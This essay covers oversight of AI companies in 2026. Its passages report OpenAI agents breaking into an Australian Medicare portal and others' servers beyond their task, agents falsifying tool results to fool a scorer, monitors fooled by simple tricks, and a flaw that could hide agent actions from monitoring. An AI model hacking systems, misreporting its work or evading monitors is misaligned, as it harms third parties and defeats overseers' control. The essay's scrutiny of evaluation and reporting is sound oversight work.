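It also concerns only what the investigators knew. Suppose OpenAI had a record of the same agents attacking another company on July 16, and never shared it. The investigators would have had nothing to write about it and OpenAI nothing to redact, so the statement would still be true. (The example is invented.)

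The statement also doesn't cover changes of tone. METR says that OpenAI gave feedback beyond redactions, and that METR responded by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Much of this may have improved the report, but readers can't tell which sentences changed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, used almost the same wording. Such a statement may not always be available, though. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in a separate exercise that summer, they could not independently disclose the redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

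### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling the dates, the questions, the data and the published text. OpenAI could also decline to invite the same people next time. The critics compare this arrangement unfavourably with air-crash investigation in the United States, where a public agency can investigate without the airline's permission.

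METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it was aware its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims. It took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It describes OpenAI as very forthcoming.

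The drafts partly support METR. In early August, METR told OpenAI that it was happy to publish on the existing data if it could describe the gaps clearly, and OpenAI chose that option. The August 7 draft then included a warning about the missing transcripts, and five days later OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. The freedom to describe gaps led to better evidence, whether OpenAI acted from scientific interest or because the warning would have looked bad in print.

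The published findings also include much that OpenAI would probably have preferred to avoid, such as falsified tool results in its transcripts. Concern for future access probably had the least effect on the counts and the sampling tests. It could more easily have influenced the choice of emphasis and METR's praise for the exercise as an "excellent precedent".

The critics' strongest argument is about the investigation's scope. Even with complete freedom over the wording, the investigators could not have told the public whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because that was not one of their questions.

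### The Medicare portal

Outsiders can't investigate an incident they haven't heard of. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out for almost three months.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released on November 23. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then hacked into the portal of an agency called Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

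OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, Australian time, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse, given how many runs OpenAI had to search. During the second, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server that the server's owner didn't know about, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too.

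At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thinks it is better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

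That last admission makes the delay more serious. Hugging Face noticed its own intruders, but Services Australia apparently had to rely on OpenAI alone to find out. Early notice would have let the agency search its own logs, which might have established the facts sooner than OpenAI could by itself.

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, so it may well find more incidents.

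### What companies have to report

Australia is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. California, New York and the European Union already have laws on incident reporting:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, for a narrow class of incidents |
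| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A state office for AI oversight | 72 hours | Probably, for a similar class |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the code | Usually not |

SB 53 applies to the developers of the most capable models, whether or not they have released the model in question. But most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

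Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified tool results in the Hugging Face case come close to meeting this definition, since ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer in small experiments. The Medicare break-in almost certainly falls outside the definition.

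A second California rule, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. State law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, so they reach officials but not the public.

New York's definitions largely follow California's. The RAISE Act will therefore make companies report faster without greatly widening what they must report.

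The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model that led the attack. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it does not extend those duties to models outside the Act.

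The duty might still apply for two reasons. First, OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, so the duty might apply through that model. Second, the Act's preamble exempts a company's own model only when the company uses it for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights, and a regulator could argue that breaking into another company's servers is not purely internal. Neither argument seems certain to succeed.

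These deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or its model's part in it, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in. If the incident had qualified, the 29 days that followed would have exceeded every deadline in the table. To cover such cases, a law would need a broader trigger, such as an agent accessing somebody else's system without authorisation.

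The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can obtain records that no reporting rule covers, but officials have to know enough about those records to request them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, before anything has gone wrong. American nuclear plants and the largest banks already have resident government inspectors.

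The evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and catch harmful behaviour, and whether flags reach someone in time. They could send test activity through the live system, attack the monitors directly, and try to reproduce the catch rates that the company reports. To check escalation, they could count the flagged transcripts that later filters discard and measure how long the others wait for a reviewer.

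Such checks have found real problems in pilot exercises. In METR's March test at Anthropic, simple tricks reliably fooled the company's monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack. The summer exercise at OpenAI revealed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Escalation has had less scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account of the Anthropic test doesn't mention any assessment of escalation, and that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human reviews in its monitoring.

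They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, then to government if the company failed to act.

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may grow too friendly with its staff. Charnock et al. suggest periodic reviews of the findings by the evaluators' colleagues outside the company, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job there. These precautions are sensible, but under a voluntary scheme the company still chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

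The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

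On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its internal risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. METR (2026) has since published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitors still depends on agreement about its scope.

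The terms of publication have changed a good deal during the year. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Later agreements gave evaluators more freedom:

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Remote use of the model, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
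| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Public summary only; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, July to August | Transcripts, board messages and nine researchers | OpenAI could redact any non-public information; METR could state whether the cuts mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Similar to internal risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
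| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

An unusual condition in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets Apollo publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The condition protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish employees' accounts, which are the evidence the company is otherwise least able to control.

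In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept its promise of employee-level access. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which would have been the most relevant question on June 27.

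Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from interviews, whatever access their contracts give them.
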